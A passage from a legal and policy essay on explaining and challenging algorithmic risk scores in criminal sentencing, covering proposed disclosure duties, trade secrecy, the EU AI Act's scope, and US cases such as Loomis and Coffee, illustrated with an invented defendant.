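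For the individual score, the clause should include the recomputation test:

> The report's author must serve papers that list every answer entered for the defendant, the source of each answer, the version of the instrument, and how much each answer raises or lowers the score relative to the average person sentenced in this court. Anyone with these papers and the published formula must be able to recompute the printed score.

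If an answer records an opinion, its source is the named person who gave it and the facts they relied on. A "yes" to a question about "notable disciplinary issues" would not meet the requirement if the evaluator could not list any. The clause also rules out models whose scores nobody can recompute. A legislature that wants to allow complex models could let the defence run the agency's software instead, although rerunning faulty software would reproduce its errors.

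The counterfactual duty should cover the entries in dispute:

> If the defendant disputes an entry, the report's author must recalculate the score using the defendant's version. If the defendant disputes several entries, the author must recalculate it for each one separately and for all of them together. This requirement applies to every kind of entry, including past convictions.

If the invented defendant disputes both the employment entry and the breach of supervision, the report would give three recalculated scores, all medium. The judge would not see a general list of hypothetical changes, which the eight judges in Yacoby and colleagues' study mistook for real changes.

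The last clause puts numbers where many reports have adjectives:

> Next to the score, the report must state how many in 100 people with similar scores in this jurisdiction received a new conviction, how many people that figure is based on, and the 95% interval for the score. If the interval crosses a threshold, the report must name the risk categories on both sides.

The original report on the invented defendant would have shown that 55 of the 100 people with similar scores received a new conviction. It would have given the interval as 0.58 to 0.78 and the category as "medium or high". A phrase such as "Confidence: moderate" would not meet this duty, and neither would the general warnings that Wisconsin requires after *Loomis*, which contain no figures.

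#### Too much paper, and paper that nobody checks

A judge with a full list of cases won't read four long explanations, so the judge's copy could be half a page with the score, the category, the local reoffending rate and any dispute that would change the category. The defence would get the answers and sources, and the formula and test results would stay on a public website.

An agency could also produce every document on time without anyone checking that the numbers are right. To prevent this, an independent inspector could draw 50 reports at random each year, recompute the scores from the papers served and publish how many match. If 5% of scores were wrong, a sample of 50 would include at least one wrong score 92% of the time. If only 1% were wrong, the chance would fall to 39%, so catching rare mistakes would still depend on defence lawyers. The inspector should also compare some of the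 answers with their source documents.

### Trade secrets

Vendors will object most to publishing the weights. CDT's *Trade Secrets and Algorithms as Barriers to Social Justice* (2017) argued that trade secret law shields sentencing algorithms from scrutiny and has no mechanism for weighing that protection against the harm it causes. Legislatures and courts can add such a mechanism in at least three ways.

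Idaho chose the simplest option in a 2019 law on pretrial risk tools. The statute, reproduced in FindLaw's *Pretrial risk assessment tools*, bars a tool's builders and users from relying on trade secrecy to block disclosure of the material behind the tool in a criminal or civil case.

In CK's case, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a company claiming a trade secret must show the information to the court or the data protection authority, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the other side may see. An Austrian law had, as a rule, denied people access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. The Court ruled that EU law does not allow this, because the court or authority must weigh the interests in each case.

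A judge who allows partial access can issue a protective order that lets the defence lawyer and an expert study the weights but forbids them to pass the weights on. The EU's trade secrets directive has similar measures for lawsuits over stolen secrets. Under the directive, a court can limit who sees a document, but the group must include at least one person from each side and their lawyers.

Protective orders are a poor permanent solution for risk scores. The same formula may score thousands of defendants, and each defendant's lawyer would have to ask for an order and find an expert. If the first expert found a wrong weight, the order might prevent that expert from telling the next defendant.

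A purchasing contract can solve the problem once for everybody:

> The supplier agrees that the agency may publish the formula, weights, thresholds and version history, and will not claim trade secrecy over them in any criminal case.

The agency has the most bargaining power before it signs, so the term belongs in the call for bids. If an instrument is already under contract, courts could use protective orders until the contract is renewed. Some companies may decide not to bid. According to O'Shaughnessy, the sponsor of Idaho's law expected it to shift development towards nonprofit organisations. O'Shaughnessy found no evidence that Idaho counties had adopted more sophisticated tools since, but could not tell whether the law was the reason.

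### Does a simple formula count as AI?

An agency can avoid even a well-written duty to explain if its instrument falls outside the law's definition. The AI Act covers only "AI systems", and the Dutch inspectorate decided that OxRec was one but that the Static-99R and the two related instruments were not. Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026), in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, found that distinction unconvincing.

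The Act's definition depends largely on whether a system *infers* from its input how to produce an output, such as a prediction. The inspectorate argued that OxRec does, because its developers fitted it to records labelled with who had reoffended and when, as in supervised machine learning. They used Cox regression, a 1970s method for estimating patients' survival. OxRec does not keep learning while officers use it, but under the definition an AI system *may*, rather than must, adapt after deployment.

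Bijlsma and colleagues think purpose separates classical statistics from machine learning better than complexity does. Classical statistics mainly tests explanations, while machine learning predicts new cases, and OxRec's purpose is prediction. One could reasonably object that in Cox regression people choose the inputs and how to combine them, and the algorithm estimates only the weights, whereas a neural network can detect, without being programmed to look for it, that young people with many convictions, say, form a separate risk group. However, Bijlsma and colleagues point out that naive Bayes, a common method for filtering spam, also estimates weights within a fixed structure, and computer scientists call it machine learning.

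In its guidelines, the European Commission favours a broad reading, with an exception for very simple predictions such as using last week's average temperature to forecast tomorrow's. OxRec is too complex for that exception. But the guidelines are not binding, and Bijlsma and colleagues consider a narrower reading defensible too, so the Court of Justice will have to decide.

The inspectorate excluded the Static-99R because people wrote its scoring rules. Bijlsma and colleagues reply that the exception for rules made by people seems intended for software such as a database filter, and that the Static-99R also rests on statistical research. But if an officer fills it in on paper, it is not the "machine-based system" that the definition requires.

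The invented model would be an AI system under the inspectorate's reasoning because it is software with weights estimated from data. Its points table puts every possible defendant in the same category as the software does, but an officer can add up the points on paper. The agency could therefore avoid the Act by printing the table, without changing the defendant's high rating.

Bijlsma and colleagues leave the dilemma open. A broad definition could bring everyday statistics in schools, banks and hospitals under the Act, while a narrow one could exclude formulas that affect whether someone goes to prison. A law written only for sentencing can avoid the problem by defining its scope by use:

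> These duties apply to any score or category that a sentencing court receives and that estimates future offending by applying a formula, points table or statistical model to facts about a person, whether on paper or by computer. If an officer has changed the category, the report must give the original one and the officer's reasons.

### How existing rules compare

None of the rules in the table requires all four explanations for a risk score at sentencing.

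| Rule | Global description | Local explanation | Counterfactual | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho (pretrial only) | Yes, open to the public | Yes, the party can review the data and calculations | No, but the party can work it out | Only what the validation records contain |
| Virginia | No | No | No | No |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Yes, for the organisation using the system | In part, for the organisation using the system | No | Accuracy of the system as a whole |
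| AI Act, Article 86 | No | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | No | No |
| Law Enforcement Directive | No | The person's data and available information on its origin | No | No |
| GDPR, after CK's case (rarely applies to sentencing) | Procedure and principles | Which personal data the system used, and how | Can be sufficient | No |

#### Idaho and Virginia

Idaho's law took effect on 1 July 2019 and was the first of its kind in an American state, according to EPIC's *Idaho Enacts Law Requiring Transparency in Pre-Trial Risk Assessments* (2019). Counsel Stack's *Idaho Code § 19-1910* (2026) has the same wording. The law opens the data and records behind a tool to public inspection and testing, and it comes close to meeting the recomputation test by letting a party in a criminal case review the calculations behind the defendant's score.

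A legislature copying this law should close its gaps. The law covers only tools used for bail and release conditions, so it doesn't apply to a score in a presentence report. It sets no deadline, and it gives the right of review when a court "has considered" the tool, which may be too late for someone the court has already detained. It requires agencies to open their records but doesn't require anyone to test the tool. If "all" data includes individual records of past defendants, publishing it could violate their privacy, so a similar law should require the agency to remove identifying details.

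The first version of the bill would also have banned tools that were not "free from bias". O'Shaughnessy describes how a computer scientist told legislators that definitions of fairness conflict, and another witness asked who would pay for the assessments. Legislators dropped the ban, and the rest of the bill passed almost unanimously, because people who disagreed about whether the tools were biased could still agree to let outsiders examine them. The drawback is that the law relies on outsiders to do so. A national organisation used the law to obtain records, but the Idaho groups O'Shaughnessy consulted had no continuing project devoted to these tools.

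The Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* (2025) covers sentencing and requires a judge or other responsible person to make the decision. Its definition of such a tool includes "any machine-based system or algorithm" that makes predictions from data, so the law avoids most of the Dutch argument about simple formulas.

However, the law requires no explanation. A defendant may raise "any challenge or objection permitted by law", which adds nothing to the challenges other laws already permit. An earlier text of the bill, available from Virginia's Legislative Information System, would have barred decisions based "solely" on a tool's output, but the final version requires only human involvement. A judge who copied the category without reading the file would have broken the earlier rule but could argue that they had complied with the enacted one.

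#### The AI Act

Point 6 of Annex III to the AI Act classes systems that assess a person's risk of reoffending as high-risk when they are used by or on behalf of law enforcement authorities. The Act's definition of these authorities includes bodies that carry out criminal penalties, so this entry suits a probation service's instrument better than the one Sun and Shen rely on, which concerns AI that helps judges research and apply the law.

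Article 13 requires the developer to supply instructions covering the system's purpose, accuracy and limitations, including its performance for particular groups where appropriate. These instructions provide much of a global description, but they go to the agency, not the defendant. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it and disregard its output. Sun and Shen quote it as requiring overseers to "fully understand" the system, but that wording comes from the 2021 draft. The final Act uses "properly understand", which is less demanding but no easier to test.

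Neither article applies yet. *Article 113*, as amended in July 2026, delays both for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) attributes the compliance problems partly to late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that standards bodies have finished only one of the standards, on quality management. A developer who follows the official standards counts as complying with the Act, so the missing standards could largely determine what "sufficiently transparent" means in practice.

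Instruments already in use may have longer to comply. The original Act gave public authorities until 2 August 2030 to make existing systems meet its requirements, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the amendment clarified which systems qualify for this grace period.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act comes closest to giving defendants a right to an explanation. A person seriously affected by a decision can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. *EU AI Act Article 86*, an unofficial guide from agentliability-eu.pages.dev, points out that the right also covers decisions in which a human takes part.

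Two difficulties could leave a defendant without an explanation. First, Article 86 appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, because the amendment did not delay it. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the article that classifies systems as high-risk does not apply until December 2027. An agency could argue that no system is legally high-risk before then, while a defendant could reply that being listed in Annex III is enough. Second, the right concerns decisions made by the "deployer", the organisation that uses the system. At sentencing, the probation service uses the instrument, but the judge makes the decision. Unless courts also count as deployers, the defendant may have nobody to ask for an explanation.

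#### Why the GDPR usually does not apply

When a court, prosecutor or public probation service works on a sentence, the relevant EU law is normally the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016, which each member state has to put into its own law. Article 2(2)(d) of the GDPR excludes data processing by competent authorities for preventing, investigating or prosecuting crimes or carrying out criminal penalties. Sun and Shen write that AI-assisted sentencing falls "squarely within" Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, because a sentence has legal effects "of the highest magnitude". A sentence does have such effects, but the exclusion applies regardless of how serious they are. The GDPR may still apply to a vendor that uses the data for its own purposes, or to a probation organisation that national law does not treat as a competent authority.

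Article 22 would be a weak basis even if the GDPR applied, because a judge decides the sentence. A defendant could cite the Court of Justice's 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, which treated a credit score as an automated decision in its own right when a lender relies heavily on it. The defendant would then need to show that the judge relied on the risk score to a similar degree.

The Law Enforcement Directive also restricts solely automated decisions. It gives people a right of access to their data and any available information about where the data came from, and they can have inaccurate data corrected. This could help the invented defendant correct the employment entry. But the right of access doesn't include the GDPR's "meaningful information about the logic involved". A right to an explanation appears only in recital 38, part of the introductory text, which cannot create a duty by itself.

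Another provision, Article 7, would help with answers like the one about "notable disciplinary issues". It requires authorities to distinguish, as far as possible, between data based on facts and data based on personal assessments. A probation service could do this by marking each answer on the form as one or the other.

Member states may give people stronger protection than the Directive requires, so they could adopt the four duties without waiting for December 2027. They would need to word them carefully, because the AI Act limits the extra restrictions countries can place on AI systems. A rule of criminal procedure about which documents the parties must receive before sentencing seems safer than a new technical standard for the software.

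## Challenging a sentence when the explanation is missing or wrong

Where no statute sets duties like these, a defendant must challenge a risk score under more general rights. In the United States, the main one is the constitutional right to due process, which includes the right to be sentenced on accurate information. The leading case on risk scores is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), which allowed judges to consider a score even though its formula was secret.

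A challenge has five steps: get the completed assessment before sentencing, object to what is wrong with it, ask the judge for reasons that would support the sentence without the score, appeal, and request a specific remedy. The order matters because an appeal court may refuse to hear an objection that the defence could have raised at sentencing.

Suppose the invented defendant really is unemployed, but another person with the same name committed the breach of supervision. The report gives a probability of 0.69 and the category "high". Without the breach, the probability would be 0.55 and the category would be "medium".

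### Getting the completed assessment

In *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), a judge imposed a death sentence partly because of information in a presentence report that the lawyers had not seen. As the Wisconsin Supreme Court recounted, the leading opinion in the US Supreme Court found that this violated due process because the defendant had "no opportunity to deny or explain" the information. In 1989 a Wisconsin appeal court applied the principle to presentence reports in ordinary cases. It reasoned that no one is better placed than the defendant to correct a report, so it cannot be verified until the defendant has read it.

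An agency can disclose a score without disclosing the answers behind it. In *State v Walls* (2017), a Kansas trial judge relied on a defendant's LSI-R, a questionnaire about risks and needs, to set probation conditions but refused to let him see it. The Kansas Court of Appeals vacated the sentence and sent the case back with directions. The decision is a memorandum opinion, which Kansas courts do not treat as binding precedent, but it is useful to cite. The argument for access should be at least as strong when a judge is considering prison.

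The invented defendant's lawyer needs both the completed form and the supervision file. The form would show only that someone answered "yes" to the question about a breach, while the file would show a date of birth that isn't the defendant's.

The lawyer should also make sure the assessment is in the court record, because an appeal court can't correct a wrong entry without seeing it. In *Loomis*, the State's *Brief of Plaintiff-Respondent* (Schimel and Remington, 2016) noted that neither the presentence report nor the COMPAS evaluation was then in the appellate record.

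### *State v. Loomis*

Prosecutors in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis said he had no role in the shooting and had only driven the car afterwards. He entered pleas to two less serious charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The prosecutors dropped the other charges, but under the plea agreement the judge could still consider them.

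COMPAS rated Loomis high on all three of its risk scales, for pretrial misconduct, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. The presentence report included a warning against using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. The prosecutor cited them as sentencing factors anyway, and the judge mentioned them when ruling out probation. The judge sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years under supervision.

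At a later hearing, defence expert David Thompson testified that the court did not even know which state's population COMPAS had compared Loomis with. The judge replied that without COMPAS the sentence "would have been exactly the same".

Loomis made three due process arguments, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all of them:

| Loomis's argument | The court's answer |
|---|---|
| He could not check the score's accuracy because the formula was secret | He could check the 21 questions and answers attached to the report and argue that the scores were wrong |
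| The score described a group, so the sentence was not individual | A score can be one factor among several, but not the deciding one |
| COMPAS took gender into account | This made the predictions more accurate, and he had not shown that the judge relied on gender |

The secrecy of the formula also prevented either side from proving how COMPAS used gender. The State said that COMPAS only compared each person with others of the same gender, while Loomis argued that it treated gender as a cause of crime. Loomis did not bring a claim under the Equal Protection Clause, which limits how governments may treat men and women differently, so the court did not decide whether such a claim would succeed.

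#### Are the answers and the score enough?

Schimel and Remington argued that Loomis knew the questions, the recorded answers and the resulting scores, and could contest any of them. They said due process did not require disclosing the formula. They noted that the US Supreme Court had allowed psychiatrists to testify about a defendant's future dangerousness, although nobody can know exactly how a psychiatrist weighs each fact. They added that reading the formula would not show whether COMPAS works. Researchers test that by following people over time and counting how many reoffend.

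Loomis's lawyer, Rosenberg (2016), replied in *Reply Brief of Defendant-Appellant* that a defendant can't question a score without knowing how the answers lead to it. The officers who completed the form didn't know how the answers led to the score either. According to their department's manual, their training had not covered the weights, and they should consult a supervisor if a court wanted testimony about the weights, the validation or the science.

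The State was right that researchers can test an instrument without its formula, but such tests would not reveal a mistake in one person's score. The comparison with psychiatrists is weaker, because a lawyer can ask a psychiatrist under oath how much a particular fact mattered. Nobody at Loomis's sentencing could have answered that question about COMPAS.

Loomis offered one correction when he told the sentencing court that he had a job. According to the State's brief, which summarises the company's guide, the pretrial scale commonly uses employment status and the violence scale includes problems with work or education. Without the weights, nobody in court could tell whether the job would have changed either score.

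Even the defence expert, Thompson, was wrong about the inputs. He testified that the risk scales used only criminal history, current age and age at first offence, and the State used the same guide to correct him. He could have checked the list of inputs, but the company kept their weights secret.

#### Limits on using the score

The court upheld the sentence without dissent but restricted how judges may use COMPAS. They may use it to find low-risk people who could avoid prison, to help assess whether someone can be supervised safely in the community, and to set the conditions of supervision. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, or as the deciding factor in whether community supervision would be safe. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

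These rules overlap. If the only options are probation and prison, a judge who decides that community supervision would be unsafe has also decided on prison. The judge who sentenced Loomis cited the risk tools while ruling out probation, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court found no violation.

Indiana's highest court had tried to make a similar distinction in *Malenchik v. State* (2010). It held that risk scores were not aggravating or mitigating circumstances and should not determine the total length of a sentence, but could guide how a person serves it. But it also allowed judges to use the scores when deciding whether to suspend all or part of a sentence, which can determine whether someone goes to prison.

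#### The required warnings

The Wisconsin court also required written warnings in every presentence report that includes a COMPAS score. They cover some of the same ground as the four explanations:

| Explanation | What the *Loomis* warnings provide | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Global description | The weights are secret, the comparison sample is national, nobody has completed a Wisconsin validation, some studies raise concerns about race, and COMPAS was not developed for sentencing | The formula, the thresholds and local error rates |
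| Local explanation | Nothing | How much each answer raised or lowered the score |
| Counterfactual explanation | Nothing | Whether correcting a disputed entry would change the category |
| Uncertainty statement | The score identifies high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals | The local reoffending rate and an interval |

Every defendant gets the same warnings, so a judge can't use them to tell a reliable score from an unreliable one. They would be the same even if the invented defendant's file wrongly listed a breach. The defence can still cite them when it asks for local figures, because the court expected agencies to update the warnings once a Wisconsin validation existed.

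#### Two concurring opinions and a refusal

Chief Justice Patience Roggensack agreed with the result but wrote separately to explain that a judge could *consider* COMPAS, while *relying* on it for the sentence would violate due process.

Justice Shirley Abrahamson would have required judges to explain on the record COMPAS's strengths, weaknesses and relevance to the case. She wrote that the court's lack of understanding of the tool had been "a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked both lawyers how it worked and got few answers, yet the court had refused a brief from its maker, Northpointe. Abrahamson thought the court should have accepted the brief and read it with care because of the company's financial interest.

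In June 2017, the US Supreme Court declined Loomis's request to review the case. The refusal does not mean the justices agreed with the Wisconsin court, and *Loomis* binds only courts in Wisconsin.

### Objecting at sentencing

A defendant who doesn't object to an error in the presentence report may lose the right to challenge it later, which lawyers call *forfeiture*. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Donavinn D. Coffee* (2020) discusses three earlier cases in which defendants lost claims about presentence reports this way. According to the lead opinion, the defence receives the report before the hearing, so it has time to check it and prepare an objection. The same reasoning would apply to a risk score in the report.

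Donavinn Coffee's claim survived because the prosecutor first mentioned the false information at the hearing. Six of the seven justices agreed on this point, but three of them dissented from the outcome, so under Wisconsin's rules the reasoning is not a majority holding.

In *State v. Gordon* (2018), the Iowa Supreme Court refused to decide a due process challenge to risk tools on direct appeal because the defendant had not raised it at sentencing.

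A defendant who has forfeited an objection usually has to argue that the lawyer was ineffective. That means proving that a competent lawyer would have objected and that the failure to object harmed the defendant, which is much harder than objecting on time.

For the invented defendant, a written objection could be short:

> The report records a breach of supervision. The supervision file shows that the breach was by another person, with a different date of birth. We ask the court to strike the entry and order a new calculation. Without the entry, the published formula gives a probability of 55% and a category of medium.

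The last sentence shows why the mistake matters. A judge who hears only that "the file contains an error" may reasonably assume the effect is small.

#### When an objection could backfire

The lead opinion in *Coffee* recognised that a lawyer who disputes a fact may prompt an investigation that turns up something more damaging.

Suppose the officer, while checking the invented defendant's record, finds a fourth conviction that the report had missed. Removing the breach and adding the conviction gives a probability of 0.62, which is still high, and the judge now knows about another crime. If the formula is public, the lawyer can use the completed form to work out the effect of a correction privately before raising it, but if the formula is secret, the lawyer has to ask the agency for a new score without knowing what it will be.

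#### Objecting to the instrument

A defendant can also argue that the instrument is unreliable, but the rules of evidence offer little help. Schimel and Remington noted that Wisconsin exempts sentencing from those rules, including its standard for scientific evidence. Facts at sentencing also don't need to be proved beyond a reasonable doubt. The Indiana Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge in *Malenchik*, reasoning that trial judges know the law and consider only what is properly before them.

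Federal Rule of Evidence 1101 also exempts sentencing from nearly all the evidence rules. In August 2025 the federal judiciary published for comment a draft Rule 707, which would apply the reliability standard for expert testimony to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert. Because of the exemption, the draft would not help a defendant challenge a risk score at sentencing even if it took effect.

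The defence can still ask the judge to hear an expert and to give the score less weight. General criticism of an instrument may achieve little, because the other side can usually cite a favourable study. In *Loomis*, the court considered a 2007 California study that found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among the state's prisoners, and a 2010 California report that called it reliable. The court responded to the conflicting evidence with warnings.

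The lawyer can make a stronger objection with local figures. They can ask the judge to use the invented county's rate of 55% for people rated high, instead of the printed 69%, without having to argue that risk instruments are bad in general.

The lawyer can also challenge only part of an assessment. An earlier Wisconsin ruling, quoted in *Loomis*, allows a judge to accept some parts of a COMPAS report and reject others. A defendant might therefore ask the court to disregard the risk score but use the information about treatment needs.

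#### Canada: a duty to check the instrument

The Supreme Court of Canada took a different approach in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018). Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner, objected that the federal prison service used several psychological and risk tools on Indigenous prisoners without showing that the tools worked for that group. By law, the service must take all reasonable steps to ensure its information about prisoners is accurate. The court held that the service had breached this duty because it had long known of the concern and had not done the research needed to resolve it.

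Ewert did not have to prove that his own scores were wrong. But his constitutional claims failed, and he won only a declaration that the service had broken the law, which did not by itself change any decision about him. The case also concerned decisions in prison, not sentencing. Still, it shows how a statute can make the agency responsible for missing research. In *Loomis*, the court responded to the missing Wisconsin study only by requiring another warning.

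### Asking for reasons that stand without the score

Loomis's judge said the score had only reinforced a conclusion drawn from other facts. A judge may sincerely believe this, but a score that confirms a decision can still affect it. If a low score would have made the judge reconsider probation, the high score mattered because it removed a reason to do so. The defence can ask whether the court would have considered a different sentence if the score had been low.

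The confirmation may also be weaker than it looks, because the score repeated much of the record that it seemed to confirm. Loomis's judge listed his criminal history, his history on supervision and the risk tools together. But the COMPAS questions covered how often Loomis had returned to custody while on parole, faced new charges on probation and been arrested.

In the invented model, for example, convictions and the breach supply 1.50 of the 2.80 log-odds that the defendant's facts add to the starting value. A judge who cites the record and then treats the score as separate support counts those facts twice. If someone else committed the breach, the record and the score contain the same mistake.

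Asking the judge for reasons independent of the score can hurt the defence, because if the judge lists several, the State can later cite them to argue that an error in the score made no difference. The lawyer should therefore ask for a corrected score before asking for reasons. If the judge refuses to correct it, the lawyer should ask how the disputed entry affected the decision, so that the transcript contains an answer.

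### Proving inaccuracy, reliance and harm on appeal

In Wisconsin, a defendant who seeks a new sentence because of false information must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the information was inaccurate and that the judge actually relied on it. The State must then prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the error was *harmless*, meaning that the judge would have imposed the same sentence without it.

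#### How Coffee proved an error and lost

Coffee pleaded guilty to armed robbery, attempted armed robbery and recklessly endangering safety after robbing one man at gunpoint and shooting another. At sentencing, the prosecutor described a 2011 arrest for armed robbery as "alarming". The judge mentioned it twice and treated it as part of an "escalating" pattern. Coffee received 13 years in prison and nine under supervision.

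Police had in fact arrested Coffee on suspicion of strong-arm robbery, which involves force but no weapon, and released him. According to the police report, a victim looked at Coffee's face and said he was not involved. The robber had tattoos on his arms, and Coffee had none.

The State accepted that the information was inaccurate and that the judge had relied on it, but Coffee still lost by four votes to three. The majority reasoned that his behaviour was escalating even without counting the arrest, because he had two earlier convictions and had now shot someone. The judge had also stressed the harm to the victims, gun violence in Milwaukee and the need to protect the public.

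Justice Ann Walsh Bradley, who had written the *Loomis* opinion, dissented. She agreed that Coffee's crimes required prison, but said this did not show he would have received the same number of years. She thought nobody could be sure beyond a reasonable doubt that the judge would have seen the same pattern without the false arrest.

Bradley had the better argument about the length of the sentence. The judge called the arrest a "significant concern", and his other reasons explain why Coffee went to prison more clearly than why he got 13 years. A defendant with a risk score also has difficulty showing how much it affected the sentence's length, because judges rarely state how many months a factor added.

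#### An accurate answer about a mistaken arrest

Justice Daniel Kelly voted with the majority but objected that Wisconsin judges may count an arrest at sentencing even if no conviction follows. Police can arrest the wrong person, he wrote, so an arrest by itself is only "a question mark" about someone's character.

Risk instruments make this problem harder to challenge. Loomis's COMPAS form recorded 12 previous arrests. If one of them had been a case of mistaken identity, 12 would still have been the correct number of arrests, so a defendant in that position can't win by showing that the form is inaccurate. The better argument is that the arrest is irrelevant to future offending and that the court should ask for a score without it.

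#### What counts as reliance?

Roggensack's distinction between considering a score and relying on it is hard to apply when the information is inaccurate. Under the test in *Coffee*, a judge relies on information by giving it "explicit attention" or "specific consideration", so that it forms part of the basis for the sentence. A judge who only considers a score in Roggensack's sense could therefore be relying on it under *Coffee*.

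*Loomis* shows how unclear the word "relied" is. The State conceded in its brief that the trial judge had relied on COMPAS, but the Wisconsin Supreme Court found that the judge "essentially gave it little or no weight". A defence lawyer should quote each passage in which the judge used the score instead of arguing about the word.

A judge's later assurance that the sentence would have been the same should carry less weight than the original transcript. Under *Coffee*, the transcript is the most important evidence of whether an error was harmless, and the majority looked to it even though the judge had given such an assurance. In *Loomis*, the court quoted the judge's later assurance at length, although it also found support for it in the transcript.

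#### The invented defendant's appeal

Suppose the lawyer objected to the breach but the judge refused to strike it. On appeal, the lawyer can organise the case around the three questions:

| Question | The defence's evidence | The State's likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Was the information wrong? | The date of birth and fingerprints in the supervision file belong to another person | None, if the fingerprints settle it |
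| Did the judge rely on it? | The judge cited both the "high" rating and the breach | The judge mentioned them only in passing |
| Was the error harmless? | The correct category is medium, and the judge gave the breach as a reason for refusing probation | The offence was serious enough for prison anyway |

The answer to the last question depends on what the judge said. If the transcript reads, "You are high risk, and you have already shown that you won't comply with supervision", the defendant has a strong case, because the false breach supports both claims.

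The appeal would probably fail if the judge had said, "This offence requires eighteen months whatever the risk score, and I would impose the same sentence on someone with no record." The judge would then have given a complete reason that does not depend on the error.

The corrected category also helps the defence show that the error mattered, because the local reoffending rate is 55% for people rated high and 40% for those rated medium. The State could much more easily dismiss a correction that only lowered the probability from 0.69 to 0.67.

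### Choosing a remedy

The best time to fix an error is before sentencing, when the judge can strike the entry and order a new score. Afterwards the defence should ask for a remedy that matches the problem:

| Problem | Remedy to request |
|---|---|
| The agency withheld the completed assessment | Disclosure, followed by a new sentencing hearing |
| An entry was wrong | A corrected score and resentencing |
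| Nobody can recompute or validate the score | Resentencing without the score |
| The judge used a correct score for a forbidden purpose | Resentencing with reasons that do not depend on it |

Resentencing without the score works less well if the same judge remembers that it was high. The defence can ask for a different judge and for a new report that omits the old score. It should also ask the court to correct the probation file. Otherwise the false breach could reappear in the next assessment or at a parole hearing, as the answer to question 19 did when Glenn Rodríguez went back to the parole board.

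Loomis won a different argument about inaccurate information. In a separate case, where he had sold prescription drugs, the judge treated the death of the person who received the pills as an aggravating factor. Both sides later agreed that the death was unconnected to what Loomis had done, and the judge amended that sentence to three years of incarceration.

Loomis could name the false statement in the drug case, show where the judge had used it and get the State to agree that it was wrong. With COMPAS, he could show only that the score might be wrong. Access to the formula could have let him identify a specific error, if there was one, though it would not have guaranteed a better result.

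### Plea agreements, cost and delay

Most convictions in the United States follow a guilty plea, and prosecutors often ask defendants to give up the right to appeal the sentence in the plea agreement. A defendant may sign that waiver before the risk score exists. In *Loomis*, the judge ordered the presentence report only after accepting the plea. Loomis could still challenge his sentence, but a defendant who had signed a broad waiver might not be able to.

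The defence can ask for an exception before signing:

> The defendant keeps the right to challenge a sentence based on inaccurate information, including an incorrectly calculated risk score.

Prosecutors may resist because they value the certainty a waiver gives them, but this exception would preserve only appeals about inaccurate information, not every complaint that a sentence is too long.

A plea agreement can also weaken an appeal without waiving it. Coffee agreed that the State could recommend "a substantial prison sentence". When the majority later explained why the false arrest information was harmless, it noted that both sides had accepted prison.

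Challenging an entry is usually much cheaper than challenging an instrument. The hypothetical defendant needs a supervision file and perhaps a fingerprint comparison to challenge an entry. The defence needs outcome data, an expert and possibly a court order to prove that a model performs badly in one county. Defendants who can't pay for an expert have to persuade a judge to fund one, often before they have the evidence to show why they need one. Public defenders could share the cost by commissioning one analysis for all their clients in a county.

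Appeals also take a long time. Coffee was sentenced in June 2016, and the final ruling came in January 2020. A defendant with an 18-month sentence would have left prison long before then. Returning to the trial judge can be quicker. Coffee filed his motion for resentencing more than a year after the sentencing hearing, but the judge decided it in less than three months. When the sentence is short, the defence should also ask for release while the appeal is pending.

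### Could an explanation discourage a justified appeal?

A better explanation can help a defendant find an error, but it can also make a decision seem fair enough to accept. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 adults in the UK to imagine receiving an unfavourable court decision that a judge had made with help from AI. Some participants received an explanation of how the AI worked, some learned how it had reached its recommendation, and some got no explanation. A press release published by ResponseSource, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, gives the results on a seven-point scale:

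| Explanation | Average intention to appeal |
|---|---|
| None | 5.26 |
| How the AI works | 4.46 |
| How it reached this recommendation | 4.33 |

Both explanations also increased trust. Participants' confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 to 4.22. The researchers attribute much of the effect to people feeling respected, because an explanation signals that the court cares whether they understand the decision.

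A general explanation of how an AI system works reduced the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, almost as much as the 0.93-point reduction from an explanation of the recommendation. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from receiving any explanation at all. This is a reason for caution, because a general explanation can't reveal a false entry in one person's file. A court could reduce appeals by explaining the system clearly while leaving errors in individual cases uncorrected.

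Fewer appeals could be good or bad, depending on who stops appealing. Suppose 100 defendants receive unfavourable decisions and 10 of them have an error in their file that would change the result:

| | Total appeals | Appeals from the 10 people with an error |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 | 6 |
| Explanation that helps people find errors | 45 | 9 |
| Explanation that only reassures people | 45 | 4 |

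Both kinds of explanation reduce appeals by a quarter, so a court that counted only total appeals could not distinguish them. The first prevents many hopeless appeals and leads to three more justified ones, while the second discourages two people who should have appealed.

The Dublin experiment doesn't show which of these would happen in practice, because participants reported what they would want to do about an imagined decision, with no prison sentence to serve or lawyer to advise them. Even with an explanation, their average answer was above the midpoint of the scale, so many of them still leaned towards appealing.

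Evidence from real cases is scarce. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of how researchers evaluate AI in the justice system, found no study of how AI-assisted processes in the UK affected the people whose cases went through them.

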